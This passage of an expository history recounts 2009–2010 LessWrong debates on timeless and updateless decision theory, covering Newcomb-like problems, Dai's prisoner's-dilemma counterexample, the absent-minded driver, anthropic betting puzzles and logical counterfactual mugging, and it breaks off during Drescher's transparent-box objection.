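When Dai published his own theory, readers of LessWrong knew timeless decision theory (TDT) mainly from a July 2009 post in which Yudkowsky listed problems it could not solve. Someone in the institute's summer programme had asked him for a piece of safe-AI research that another person could take over and write up, and he could think of only this one. He wrote that TDT already gave the right answers in Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and Parfit's hitchhiker, but he had still not written the theory up. One reader compared this to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before he had published general relativity.

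### The July problems

Counterfactual mugging was on the list, and another problem came from Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each, leaving the other four nothing. Two of the six then offer those four an eighth each and keep a quarter each, so all six members of the new majority gain. But four agents now have nothing, and two of those with an eighth can join them to share the pie in sixths again. Some majority can always gain by changing the division.

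Hanson had concluded, hopefully, that if AIs and humans lived under one constitution, the AIs could not agree among themselves to shut the humans out, because any such pact would break up in the same way. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on that and wanted a formal theory of what ideal agents would do.

TDT was also incomplete for agents that respond to one another. It worked when the other party's behaviour depended only on what the agent chose, as the predictor's does in Newcomb's problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, you shouldn't cooperate merely because you expect the other player to, since you could then do better by defecting. You should cooperate only if they will cooperate if and only if you do. They want the same assurance about you, so their choice depends on how yours depends on theirs, and so on without end. Two agents with the same reasoning and the same payoffs can avoid this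 regress, because each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky had no method for agents without this symmetry, and one reader objected that anyone who may argue from symmetry doesn't need TDT to solve the prisoner's dilemma.

In August he described part of this difficulty as the question of who acts first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Agents that can predict each other don't need a physical act like this, or even to act earlier. One can win by settling on going straight whatever happens, provided the other foresees this and gives way. Each agent wants the other to take its decision as given, and TDT didn't determine which of them would do so.

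### The calculators and the missing node

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* appeared on 19 August, six days after Dai's post. Yudkowsky offered it as a list of starting ideas from which a reader with the right background could reconstruct the theory. His one-sentence version begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". This includes the output of every copy and simulation of that computation.

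The argument for this starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. You inspected both completely before they left Earth, but you haven't done the multiplication. If you hear that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude, before light could have travelled between them, that the one on Venus shows 56,088 too.

Standard causal graphs do not allow this conclusion. Two variables can be correlated because they share a cause. If someone copies a letter, seals the copies in two envelopes and sends them to Mars and Venus, opening one envelope tells you what is in the other. But if you read the letter before it was copied, opening the envelopes tells you nothing new. In general, once you have observed all the ancestors of two nodes, and none of their common descendants, your remaining uncertainty about one must be independent of your uncertainty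 about the other. You know the complete initial state of both calculators, so by this rule their displays should be independent.

To see how wrong that is, suppose you have narrowed the product down to ten equally likely candidates. If the displays were independent, there would be a 1% chance that both show 56,088 and a 90% chance that they disagree. With reliable calculators, the true chances are 10% and 0%.

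Yudkowsky argued that the graph must be missing a common ancestor, because the correlation remains after you have observed every physical cause. He added a node for the result of the abstract computation 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. Your uncertainty about that node is logical uncertainty, and it behaves much like uncertainty about an ordinary cause. If the transistors were slightly unreliable, and two of three calculators showed 56,088 while the third showed 56,086, you would treat each display as evidence about the true product, as you treat symptoms as evidence about a disease.

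An agent facing Newcomb's predictor is in a similar position. It may have read its own source code and know that the predictor intends to simulate it using a copy of that code, but it doesn't yet know what it will decide. Its choice and the predictor's earlier choice are correlated, though neither causes the other. Yudkowsky concluded that both must descend from an unobserved node, which he identified as the output of the agent's decision computation.

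The agent then chooses in three steps:

1. It draws a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations.
2. It takes as given the initial state of its own decision computation, including its code and preferences, so that nothing more can be inferred from its choice about whatever shaped that state.
3. It cuts the node for its own output off from that node's parents, sets it to each available act in turn, recomputes everything downstream, and picks the act with the best result.

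In symbols, the agent picks the act A that maximises:

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is how much the agent values each one. The boxed arrow stands for the counterfactual "if this computation yielded A, the outcome would be O." "This computation" is the calculation that the formula itself describes, and a program can refer to itself in this way by using the technique Kurt Gödel used to build sentences about themselves. An agent that tried to find its output by simulating itself would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and would never finish. Surgery prevents this because the agent assumes an output instead of working out which one it will produce.

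Yudkowsky claimed that TDT, with the graph set up correctly, solved 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He admitted that he could not say how to build the graph when one computation only partly resembles another, or when one reasons about another in general terms without running it. In the thought experiments, the storyteller supplies the graph. He thought TDT still improved on CDT, whose supporters had assumed that the right counterfactuals were available.

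### Working through the graph

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output node to the agent's physical act and to the predictor's forecast, and from the forecast to the content of the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the box is full with probability 0.99 when the output is set to "one box" and 0.01 when it is set to "two boxes". Surgery on the output node therefore gives the same expected payoffs that led EDT to one-boxing. A CDT agent performs surgery lower in the graph, at the physical act, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

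In the smoking lesion problem, the gene has one arrow to cancer and another to the desire to smoke. This desire is part of the agent's preferences, and so of its initial state. The agent observes that it wants to smoke and takes this into account before it considers any act. Suppose 80% of people with the craving carry the gene. No path leads from the output to the gene, so the agent's risk of cancer is the same whether or not it smokes. With the sums from the first section, smoking is worth $1,000 − $800,000 = −$799,000 and abstaining is worth −$800,000, so the agent smokes.

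CDT gives the same advice, but Yudkowsky thought its calculation was faulty. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), which he wrote soon afterwards in reply to Drescher, he points out that cutting the physical act off from its causes leaves the smoker with the ordinary rate of cancer, although smokers have a higher one. The error is harmless here, but in Newcomb's problem it leads the agent to expect a full box at the usual rate even when it takes both boxes. On the smoking lesion, a causal theorist could reply that someone who has noticed his own craving would also start from 80%. That reply works less well in Newcomb's problem, where the agent can know its source code and still not know its decision.

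One reader proposed a version of the problem in which everybody wants to smoke and the gene only strengthens the desire, so people who examine their own preferences may still not know whether they carry it. This weakens the claim that self-knowledge resolves the problem, but it doesn't change what TDT recommends, because the surgery still keeps the choice from counting as evidence about the gene.

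To handle Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent must also recompute events that depend on its output, even when it already knows how they turned out. When the man reaches town, he knows that the driver picked him up. But her decision depended on her forecast of his computation, so he has to recompute her decision. If his output were "refuse", she would have left him in the desert. He therefore pays, without having bound himself beforehand.

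Another reader asked about a version of Newcomb's problem in which someone hands you a slip of paper with a large number on it just before you choose. The number is prime if the million is in the box and composite if it isn't. Yudkowsky drew the graph with arrows from the output to the predictor's choice, and from that choice to the selection of a number that passes or fails a primality test. Your output therefore influences which number is on the slip, but not whether that particular number is prime. Once you have decided to take one box, you can infer that the number is prime.

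### Drescher's metacircular theory

Drescher wondered whether Yudkowsky's argument assumed what it was supposed to prove. The hard part of Newcomb's problem is justifying the inference "if I take both boxes, the simulation does so too", and Yudkowsky seemed to get it by stipulating that changing one node changes every instance of the computation. Drescher thought this would be a greater worry when the programs were only roughly alike.

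Yudkowsky answered with the calculator example. He held that, as the problem is set up, the two choices are correlated, neither causes the other, and inspecting the source code doesn't remove the correlation. He invited anyone who disagreed to produce a different causal graph that fitted the same facts. This is a good argument for adding the node, but it doesn't by itself show that an agent should perform surgery there. A causal theorist could accept the extra node, agree about the calculators on Mars and Venus, and still cut the graph at the physical act. The reason to cut at the extra node instead is that agents who do so end up richer, which causal theorists had never accepted as decisive.

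In his own proposal, metacircular decision theory, Drescher tried to derive the choice of counterfactual instead of assuming it. He began with an agent that knows action A7 is worth 7 and action A6 is worth 6. The agent considers A6 and reasons, "Suppose I choose A6. I always choose the best option, and I know of one that is worth 7. So A6 must be worth at least 7." Each step is sound, but the conclusion contradicts the agent's knowledge that A6 is worth 6.

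The agent has to set aside some of its knowledge to consider an act it won't take. If it sets aside the value of A6, it will conclude that A6 is worth at least 7. If it sets aside the fact that it always chooses the best option, it can still believe that A6 is worth 6. Drescher suggested that rival decision theories differ in which facts they omit. A CDT agent keeps the laws of physics as they apply to the future, and everything about the past and present except the state of its own decision-making. He read EDT as not specifying which facts to omit. An agent that also kept all the facts about the future would conclude that choosing is pointless, and Drescher called its theory "Fatalist Decision Theory".

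In metacircular decision theory, the agent itself chooses which facts to omit. It works out which omission would lead to the best outcome, then examines that choice in the same way, repeating until another round would change nothing. In Newcomb's problem, it does better by keeping the fact that its program is equivalent to the predictor's simulation and omitting what either of them chooses, so it takes one box. Drescher added a requirement that the winning choice be consistent with everything the agent knows, because otherwise the mistaken choice of A6 could survive every round.

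Yudkowsky replied that TDT already specifies how to treat each fact. The agent recomputes everything downstream of its output but draws no new conclusions about anything upstream, so supposing A6 never leads it to revise the value of A6.

He also doubted that the metacircular procedure was a complete theory. An agent needs a way to calculate benefits before it can compare the benefits of omitting different facts. A CDT agent that starts the procedure at seven in the morning will, like the self-rewriting CDT program in the first section, settle on one-boxing only for predictions made after seven. Another round of reflection gives the same answer, so the agent stops there. An agent that started from TDT would reach a different answer. Yudkowsky therefore regarded the procedure as a test of reflective consistency, and asked whether Drescher could find any facts that TDT treated wrongly.

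Drescher was convinced on the main point. He called TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew, including his own attempts, and said he had specified the metacircular theory hastily and made it too simple to be correct.

Drescher still preferred to describe TDT from the standpoint of a particular person. If he and Yudkowsky played the prisoner's dilemma, they would share a computation only at a level of abstraction that left out what each of them wanted. Drescher cared about his own score, so he didn't want to begin by identifying himself with that abstraction. He would rather reason that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would too, in a "timeless" sense of "if" that TDT defines. He thought this was only another way of stating the theory, but that it might matter for persuading people, who are not built to follow TDT and need a reason to start, perhaps after a predictor has already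 examined them.

### Why TDT refuses Omega, and how it differs from UDT1

An agent that follows TDT pays the driver in town but refuses Omega's request in counterfactual mugging. It already knows how things have turned out in both cases, but the driver's decision and the coin flip have different positions in the graph. The driver's decision is downstream of the agent's output, so the agent recomputes it. The coin flip is not downstream of that output, so the agent leaves it at tails, as observed. Omega's reward on heads does depend on what the agent would do, but the agent now gives heads a probability of zero.

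A reader proposed fixing this by having the agent care about versions of itself that had received slightly different sensory data, and predicted that people would come to see the purely selfish agent as the real source of the problem. Yudkowsky replied that this would not help, because however much the agent cares about the person who saw heads, it multiplies whatever happens to that person by a negligible probability.

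In UDT1, the theory proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent never makes this update. As Yudkowsky understood the theory, the agent even counts instances of itself in imagined universes that it would ordinarily call logically impossible, such as one where the third decimal digit of pi is 3.

For Nesov, the difference was that a TDT agent chooses an act for its present state of knowledge, while an updateless agent chooses a strategy, which assigns an act to every state of knowledge. He did not want to become a TDT agent himself, arguing that an agent that expected counterfactual muggings would rewrite itself to be updateless, for the same reason that a CDT agent would rewrite itself before meeting Newcomb's predictor.

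Nesov was not very impressed with the updateless idea either, though he had helped to invent it. He called it "rather vacuous" because it achieved reflective consistency almost by definition. If you pick the best strategy from the start, you have no reason to change it later, but this tells you little about how to find that strategy or what your preferences should look like. Yudkowsky defended Dai's version because its agent makes the correct decision on the spot and doesn't have to fix a strategy once and for all from a privileged vantage point. Nesov agreed that the agent decides locally, but replied that each decision has to be the best one given all the others, which are made in the same way. The agent's decisions in different situations therefore have to coordinate, which he thought made the problem much like cooperation between separate agents.

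Yudkowsky's theory also seemed to Dai to be a "causal" version of timeless decision theory, whereas his own was "evidential". Dai's agent considers a strategy T by provisionally adding the axiom that its own program S is logically equivalent to T. It then recalculates everything, including its logical uncertainties, to find its expected utility, without performing surgery. Dai thought his way looked simpler, and asked what the causal way could do that his could not.

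One reader answered with an example that Yudkowsky attributed to Drescher's book. Someone observes that people usually cross the street only when it is safe, and concludes that deciding to cross will make it safe. Surgery blocks this inference because safety is a cause of the decision, not an effect. Yudkowsky was less sure that Dai's agent needed this protection. A TDT agent has already taken account of whatever went into its decision, so the difference between the two approaches might disappear in an updateless version of the theory. He had not checked whether this worked.

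They discussed the matter further in the comments on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. Dai showed how UDT1 would choose between A6 and A7. The agent runs the world program once for each action, substituting that action for the call to S, and records the resulting utility. It never infers that A6 must have been the better choice.

Yudkowsky agreed that an agent that could run the entire universe outside itself as a program might not need causal graphs. But a real computer is part of the universe. Its transistors exert a slight gravitational pull on everything else, and their states depend on a calculation that the agent hasn't finished. The agent would have to work with an approximate model and would need rules about what to infer. If you learn that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot President Kennedy, you conclude that somebody else did, but if you ask what would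 have happened had Oswald not fired, you conclude that Kennedy would probably have lived. Yudkowsky wanted to divide Dai's "mathematical intuition" into a part that invents a causal graph, which remained mysterious, and a part that computes the effects of an output on the graph, which Pearl had already explained.

After reading a paper by Pearl, Dai replied that his agent should sometimes suppose that A6 is the better action. If a very similar agent is about to face the same decision, then predicting the consequences of A6 includes predicting that the other agent will choose it too. The agent drops the assumption after making the prediction and before calculating how much it values the result. Dai couldn't see how this would cause trouble. The exchange did not establish that UDT1 needs surgery, because the answer depends on how the mathematical intuition makes its predictions, which Dai had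 left open.

He was more worried by how confidently both Yudkowsky and Nesov spoke of logical correlations. Nobody knew how to assign a probability to even one open question in mathematics, so he didn't see how anyone could calculate the correlation between two programs that were neither identical nor provably equivalent. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no formal theory of this. He had added a few simple logical inferences to causal graphs, using a single node for any two statements that imply each other.

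### Dai's counterexample

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky claims that TDT is reflectively consistent for problems in which your algorithm affects your payoff only through the type of decision you make. Within hours, Dai replied with a game that, he said, TDT clearly loses and CDT clearly wins.

Omega has built two AIs that follow TDT and cannot modify themselves. One wants to make paperclips and the other staples. You design a third AI, and Omega's AIs get to read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, without telling either whom it is facing. The payoffs are:

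| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5 each | 0 for you, 6 for the other |
| You defect | 6 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Suppose you submit a CDT program, which will defect. Each of Omega's AIs has an even chance of facing your program or the other TDT program, which will make the same choice it does. Cooperating therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, while defecting yields 1, so both TDT programs cooperate. If Omega picks your program, it defects and gets 6. If you had submitted a TDT program instead, all three would cooperate and yours would get 5. Submitting CDT is therefore better, even if you follow TDT yourself. Dai argued that if you had to play in person and could rewrite your own code, you would stop being a TDT agent before the game began.

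Yudkowsky answered that the game fell outside the class of problems he had specified. Defecting earns a CDT program 6, because Omega's AIs cooperate anyway. It would earn a TDT program only 1, because the others would reason the same way and defect too. The payoff for the same act thus depends on which algorithm performs it. The limitation is reasonable, since Omega could punish whoever follows a given theory, and so no theory could win everywhere. Dai's game is less arbitrary, though, because Omega's AIs are only trying to do well against an opponent whose code they have read. An AI might well face that situation.

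Yudkowsky also questioned whether Omega's AIs would behave as Dai expected. You submit CDT only because you foresee that they will cooperate regardless, so they might decide to defect against anyone who submits CDT, which would give you a reason to submit TDT. Dai accepted that the game then has at least two equilibria, and changed it so that Omega writes its AIs after seeing your program and they never learn that you exist. Yudkowsky thought they could still infer that you exist.

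In another version, Omega's AIs read the player's code and move first, and the player sees their move before choosing. Dai thought that a TDT player would still turn itself into a CDT agent beforehand. Yudkowsky replied that any reason to do this would also be a reason simply to defect, because a timeless theory is supposed to give the same answer at different times. Dai thought the player would gain from rewriting itself because Omega's AIs could not tell it from one that had always followed CDT. Another participant pointed out that if many agents disguised themselves this way, CDT code would itself arouse suspicion.

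Yudkowsky compared Dai's CDT player to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If TDT agents expect to meet such cardboard only rarely, they may keep cooperating, and the cardboard will outscore them without being more rational. He acknowledged that the comparison could also be used against him, because cardboard marked "take only box B" beats a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. He answered that a person who writes "D" on the cardboard because he expects TDT agents to cooperate is reasoning about how they respond to his choice, and can't also assume that his choice comes first and that they must accept it.

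Dai asked whether it was better to be reflectively consistent or to win, if one had to choose. Yudkowsky did not settle the question, and said that the main thing missing from his theory was an account of logical order.

Dai suggested that if Alice can simulate Bob but Bob can't simulate Alice, then Bob effectively moves first, regardless of when each of them acts. Bob can treat Alice's decision as a response to his own, while Alice has to take his as given. Yudkowsky objected that this puts the better predictor at a disadvantage in the game of chicken. He held that more computing power should never harm a rational agent, since the agent can always use less of it. Others replied that moving second is often an advantage, for example in war or rock-paper-scissors, and Dai agreed. Yudkowsky also wanted agents to ignore threats, so that nobody would gain by making them, while still responding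 to offers of trade, but he had no rule that would produce this behaviour. He thought that when both players want to move first, probably neither does, and he mentioned randomised strategies as a possible solution.

In Dai's last example, which needed neither Omega nor a submitted program, three TDT agents, A, B and C, play under the same random pairing. A and B believe their decisions are perfectly correlated with each other's but not with C's, and C believes its decision is independent of both. C defects. A and B cooperate, because cooperating is again worth 2.5 to them and defecting is worth 1. The outcome matches everyone's beliefs. Yudkowsky asked why the three wouldn't start from the prospect of universal defection and look for ways to make their choices depend on each other. Dai replied that A and B have no reason to try, because they expect no response from C. Yudkowsky had no general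 solution and said he was working through such cases by hand.

The argument continued for years. Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample to LDT*, credits Dai with a later version. One CDT agent enters a tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with 99 agents that follow "logical decision theory", Yudkowsky's later name for the family that includes TDT. No agent can see another's code. The 99 cooperate because otherwise they would defect against each other, and the CDT agent always defects. With the payoffs of 2009, the CDT agent averages 6 and the others about 4.95.

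Yudkowsky counters with a case in which both kinds of agent see a $20 bill in the street, and two days earlier Omega bombed an orphanage if the output of the logical agent's algorithm is to pick up the bill. The CDT agent can take the money without that consequence. It ends up $20 richer than an agent that leaves the bill alone, but the two never had the same options. The same is true in the tournament, where if a logical agent decided to defect, the other 98 would defect too. This explains why the 99 are right to cooperate, but it does not give a designer who is free to enter one program, and whose choice the others cannot detect or foresee, a reason to enter a logical agent.

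## Tests and repairs of the updateless theory, September 2009 to 2010

While Dai and Yudkowsky argued about rival agents, forum members also tried the two theories on problems that involve only one agent, or several copies of one. These problems looked easier because everyone involved wants the same thing. Most of the problems favoured the updateless theory, but one exposed a mistake in it.

### The absent-minded driver

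The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the absent-minded driver problem in 1997, and *The Absent-Minded Driver* (Dai, 2009) brought it to LessWrong. A driver comes to two intersections, X and then Y. He gets 0 if he exits at X, 4 if he exits at Y, and 1 if he drives past both. The intersections look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one, so he has to follow the same rule at both. That rule may be to exit with some fixed probability.

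Suppose he continues with probability p at each intersection. He then exits at Y with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so the plan is worth:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver who cannot randomise should always continue, which is worth only 1. One commenter noticed that this contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that any algorithm which uses randomness can be improved by making it deterministic.

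The trouble starts once the driver is on the road. When he reaches an intersection, he gives some probability α to its being X. Continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p² if he is at X, and 4 − 3p if he is already at Y, so he now wants to maximise:

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

With the plan p = 2/3, he reaches X on every trip and Y on two trips out of three, so three fifths of the intersections he meets are X. If he sets α to 3/5 and maximises his expected payoff, he gets p = 1/3. He now wants to change his plan, even though he has learned nothing on the road that he did not expect when he set out. If he uses p = 1/3 at both intersections, his average payoff drops from 4/3 to 1.

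A commenter objected that the driver can't hold α fixed while he chooses p, because α depends on p. Another worked out the dependence. Since the driver visits X once per trip and Y p times on average, α must be 1/(1 + p), and the expression becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This is largest at about p = 0.53, which is still wrong. The numerator is twice the value of the plan, because a trip that reaches both intersections is counted twice but pays only once. The denominator is the number of intersections he can expect to visit, and dividing by it moves the maximum. The formula gives the payoff the driver should expect when he finds himself at an intersection, so he could use it to price a bet offered at each one, but not to choose p. Academic philosophers have since defended 0.53, arguing that only a driver who uses it is safe from a series of bets that is certain to lose him money.

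Dai was most interested in a paper by three game theorists, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry. They rejected Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation but still thought the driver needed a special rule for decisions on the road. Under their rule, he chooses only what to do at the intersection in front of him and takes his behaviour at the other one as given. A choice is "action-optimal" if he has no reason to depart from it. The plan p = 2/3 is action-optimal. With α at 3/5, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he is willing to randomise.

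Dai pointed out two awkward consequences of the rule. Several choices can be action-optimal even though only one of them is the best plan. And if the driver cannot randomise, no choice is action-optimal, because he would rather exit at this intersection if he expects to continue at the other, and would rather continue here if he expects to exit there. Yet always continuing is the best plan available to him.

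The conflict doesn't arise in UDT1, Dai's updateless theory from the month before, because the driver's decision procedure never calculates the probability of being at X. UDT1 models the world as a program that calls this procedure up to twice, each time with a new random string as input. The procedure selects the response that gives the whole program the highest average payoff, which is to exit on one third of the possible strings.

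Dai guessed that a Nobel laureate and his two colleagues had not simply told the driver to keep to his plan because that solution was too obvious to publish, or too alien for people to follow. He also suspected that the three had been trying to fix one case of inconsistency over time without considering the whole family of such cases, and that they weren't thinking about an AI that could choose its own decision theory. When readers congratulated each other in the comments on solving the problem, Dai objected that spotting the error was the easy part. He wanted a general algorithm that made the right choice and also made sense as an account of what the driver should believe. UDT1 made the right choice but didn't provide such an account. He could not say whether TDT did either, because Yudkowsky had not specified it precisely enough to apply mechanically.

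### Twenty rooms

The same month, Yudkowsky found a problem that seemed to push even him towards not updating. It concerned anthropic reasoning, in which you treat your own existence, or your being one observer and not another, as evidence. In *Outlawing Anthropics* (2009), he imagines that you go to sleep and wake as 20 copies. A binary digit of pi that you have never calculated serves as a coin. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red, and on tails the numbers are reversed. You wake in a green room. Most people who update would now put the chance of heads at 90%.

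The experimenter then makes an offer to everyone in a green room. If they all accept, he will give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. The copies care about one another, so each adds up the gains and losses of all twenty. On heads the total is 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12. On tails it is 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52. The expected value therefore depends on when you calculate it:

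- In the green room: 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60.
- Before the experiment: 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20.

You would accept on waking, but beforehand you would want all your copies to refuse. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent that updates on anthropic evidence would rewrite itself to stop doing so if it could.

A user called Psy-Kosh replied that the puzzle did not depend on copies. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty different people discuss strategy in a room, then each draws a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse. Everyone who draws green gets the same offer as in the original puzzle. Each of them should certainly be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green, yet the group loses $20 on average if they all act on that confidence. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good point. If the puzzle was an argument against updating, it also applied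 to updating on the color of a marble.

Another reader found that updating does no harm when each person in a green room has a separate bet with the same stakes for the group. Heads then gives 18 bets worth $12 each and tails gives 2 bets worth −$52 each, so the average total is 0.5 × $216 − 0.5 × $104 = $56. Both calculations now favour accepting. In the original problem, the group has only one bet, but the person in the green room values it as if there were one for every person who has to decide. The driver makes the same error with one or two intersections instead of 18 or 2 people.

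The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a correction along these lines to Yudkowsky in conversation. It is easiest to see in Yudkowsky's version of the problem, where the agent cares only about paperclips. If everyone in a green room accepts, the experimenter makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. Someone in a green room who thinks heads is 90% likely expects a gain of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 paperclips. Bostrom proposed that each person count only a share of the responsibility, which is 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails. The expected gain becomes 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, so everyone refuses. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww". The correction works here only because dividing by the number of people deciding exactly cancels the update that their number produced. An updateless agent also refuses, without doing either the update or the division.

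Hanson thought blaming updating was a huge leap, since game theorists knew many ordinary cases in which people's choices are inconsistent over time. In one case discussed on the forum, A decides whether to cheat B, and B then decides whether to punish A, which would also hurt B. B would like to commit to punishing A for cheating, but once A has cheated, B would rather not punish him. Dai answered that B goes wrong by treating the cheating as settled. If A can predict B, B's willingness to punish makes A less likely to cheat.

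But A can use the same reasoning. A might resolve to cheat whatever B does, expecting B to foresee this and conclude that punishment is pointless. Game theorists usually rule out empty threats by working backwards from the last move, so that each player's plan has to be the best one from every point in the game. The updateless theory removed the inconsistency within a single agent, but updateless players do not accept this constraint, so more outcomes are possible when two of them play. Dai admitted that nobody knew what should replace the constraint.

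Yudkowsky conceded that the anthropic problem was a difficulty for TDT and not for UDT. He still didn't adopt UDT, partly because it could not be read as advice about what to believe. He also worried about whose probabilities matter in counterfactual mugging. If Omega is well calibrated and makes such offers systematically, you do best to be someone who pays, even if your own prior for a particular coin is lopsided. A reader later replied that UDT already allows for this. The agent should pay if:

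P(heads and Omega offers) × reward > P(tails and Omega offers) × price

Suppose your prior gives heads only a 0.5% chance. On that basis alone, the expected reward would be $50 and the expected payment $99.50, so you would refuse. If you also believe that Omega makes offers only on coins it has good reason to think fair, the two joint probabilities are about equal, and you pay. Dai still didn't understand exactly which case Yudkowsky had in mind, and Yudkowsky never explained it further.

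### From probabilities to values

Dai gave his own example of how an updateless agent handles anthropic questions. Suppose that two theories of physics are equally well supported, but one implies a universe with a trillion times as many observers. Someone who treats their own existence as evidence will be almost certain that the larger universe is real, and will see no point in a cheap experiment to decide between the theories. An updateless agent gives the two theories equal weight, but takes into account that if the larger universe is real, a trillion times as many copies of it are making this decision. If skipping the experiment saves each copy a dollar but leads to a death when the smaller universe is real, the agent has to weigh a trillion one-dollar savings against a life.

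In Dai's view, UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical problems. One participant thought the theory mostly avoided anthropic reasoning, which he found ironic because Dai had invented it to understand that subject. He pointed out that someone who went through many copying experiments in a row would observe definite frequencies, and he didn't see how those could depend on ethics.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later developed the approach in *Anthropic decision theory tech report* (2017). He describes his theory as the anthropic version of UDT, and it includes an account of self-fulfilling beliefs that agents can have about how their decisions are linked. *Outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma* recommends the simpler precaution of imagining the twenty agents with numbers tattooed on them and then stating what they care about without the words "I" and "me".

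The case for giving up anthropic updating remains disputed. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that the rules for such updates are justified in their own right as rules of belief, and that conflict with a particular decision theory is not a reason to drop them. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes the green-room puzzle to show that 90% is the wrong probability, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's actual claim, which was about how an agent would modify itself. A commenter on that defence similarly wrote that agents who could foresee their later choices would often modify themselves to become updateless, so most agents in the universe might descend from ones that had done so.

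### When the coin is a fact about pi

A few days before Yudkowsky posted his puzzle about the twenty rooms, Nesov had also used a digit of pi in place of a coin. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), the outcome of counterfactual mugging depends on whether the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even or odd. The digit is 8, so Omega asks you for the $100. Omega would have paid the $10,000 only if the digit were odd.

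Before you know the digit, paying looks as good as it did with the coin. Nesov was challenging the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different. He thought an agent that pays when the outcome depends on a coin should also pay when it depends on a digit.

In the discussion that led to the post, someone had argued that an agent does better by using whatever it can calculate. An agent that works out the digit and pays only if it is odd wins in both cases. If the digit is odd, Omega's simulation of the agent also finds an odd digit and pays, so the agent collects $10,000. If the digit is even, the agent refuses to pay and loses nothing.

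Nesov blocked this strategy by being more exact about what Omega predicts. Omega doesn't ask what you will do in reality. It asks what you would do if the digit were even, and it finds out by operating on your program. The agent above contains an instruction like this:

`if Is_Odd(Pi(n)) then give $100`

When the digit is odd, Omega replaces the condition with "false" and runs the altered program, which does not pay, so the agent gets no reward. Nesov said that we do the same thing when we ask how someone would have acted if a coin had fallen differently, since we replace what they know about the coin and leave the rest of their mind unchanged.

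This raises the question of which part of the agent's mind to alter. The result of a coin toss enters the mind at one place, as an observation, but knowledge about arithmetic can be anywhere. A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced the digit of pi with the number 0, and how Omega could then work out what he would do if 0 were odd. There seemed to be no objective answer, because Omega's result would depend on how its code was written, and an agent that knew the code would rewrite itself to suit it. The commenter concluded that no decision algorithm would be reflectively consistent if such problems counted. The difficulty does not arise if Omega asks only what the agent would do on being told that the digit is even, because Omega can then run the agent's unaltered program on that message.

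Nesov replied that the two cases differ in degree. Few of your other beliefs depend on the 10,000th digit of pi, so everything in your program that does is fairly easy to find. Whether 1 is even affects nearly everything, so the surgery would be hard and its result unintuitive. He trusted the general idea but offered no procedure for it, and the objection still applies to any agent whose knowledge of the fact is not stored in one place.

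In UDT1, Dai had assumed that an agent knows its own source code. He now suggested that Nesov's agent can't be sure that it does, because when its calculation reports "even", it may be the altered copy that Omega is running. It should therefore act as though it didn't know the digit, and pay. This would give Nesov's answer without requiring anyone to believe that pi could have been different. But if Omega made its prediction by general reasoning instead of running an altered copy, the agent would have no such reason to doubt that it knows its source code.

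Nesov had changed his mind more than once about whether a person should pay. He thought an AI acting on human preferences should pay. But people probably stop caring about the other possibility once they learn the answer, and he was unsure whether to treat that as part of what they value or as a defect.

### Drescher's objection to timeless decision theory

Drescher had called TDT the most promising theory he knew. In February 2010, his post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, based on correspondence with Yudkowsky, described what might be a serious flaw in it.

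The problem is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor has an infallible simulator, D, which determines whether you would take only the large box if you saw $1,000,000 in it. It also has a module, E, which calculates whether a certain digit of pi is zero. The digit is so far along that you can only assign a 10% probability to its being zero. The predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the large box if exactly one of these conditions is true.

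If you take both boxes whenever the large one is empty, your payoffs are:

| On seeing the million, you take | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Large box empty: $1,000 | Large box full: $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| Both boxes | Large box full: $1,001,000 | Large box empty: $1,000 | $101,000 |

Now suppose you also care very much about the digit, as though someone would pay you a billion dollars if it were zero. You see the million in the box. If you take both boxes, the simulator must have predicted this, so the box can only be full because the digit is zero. If you take one box, the digit is not zero. So it seems you should take both boxes to get the billion.

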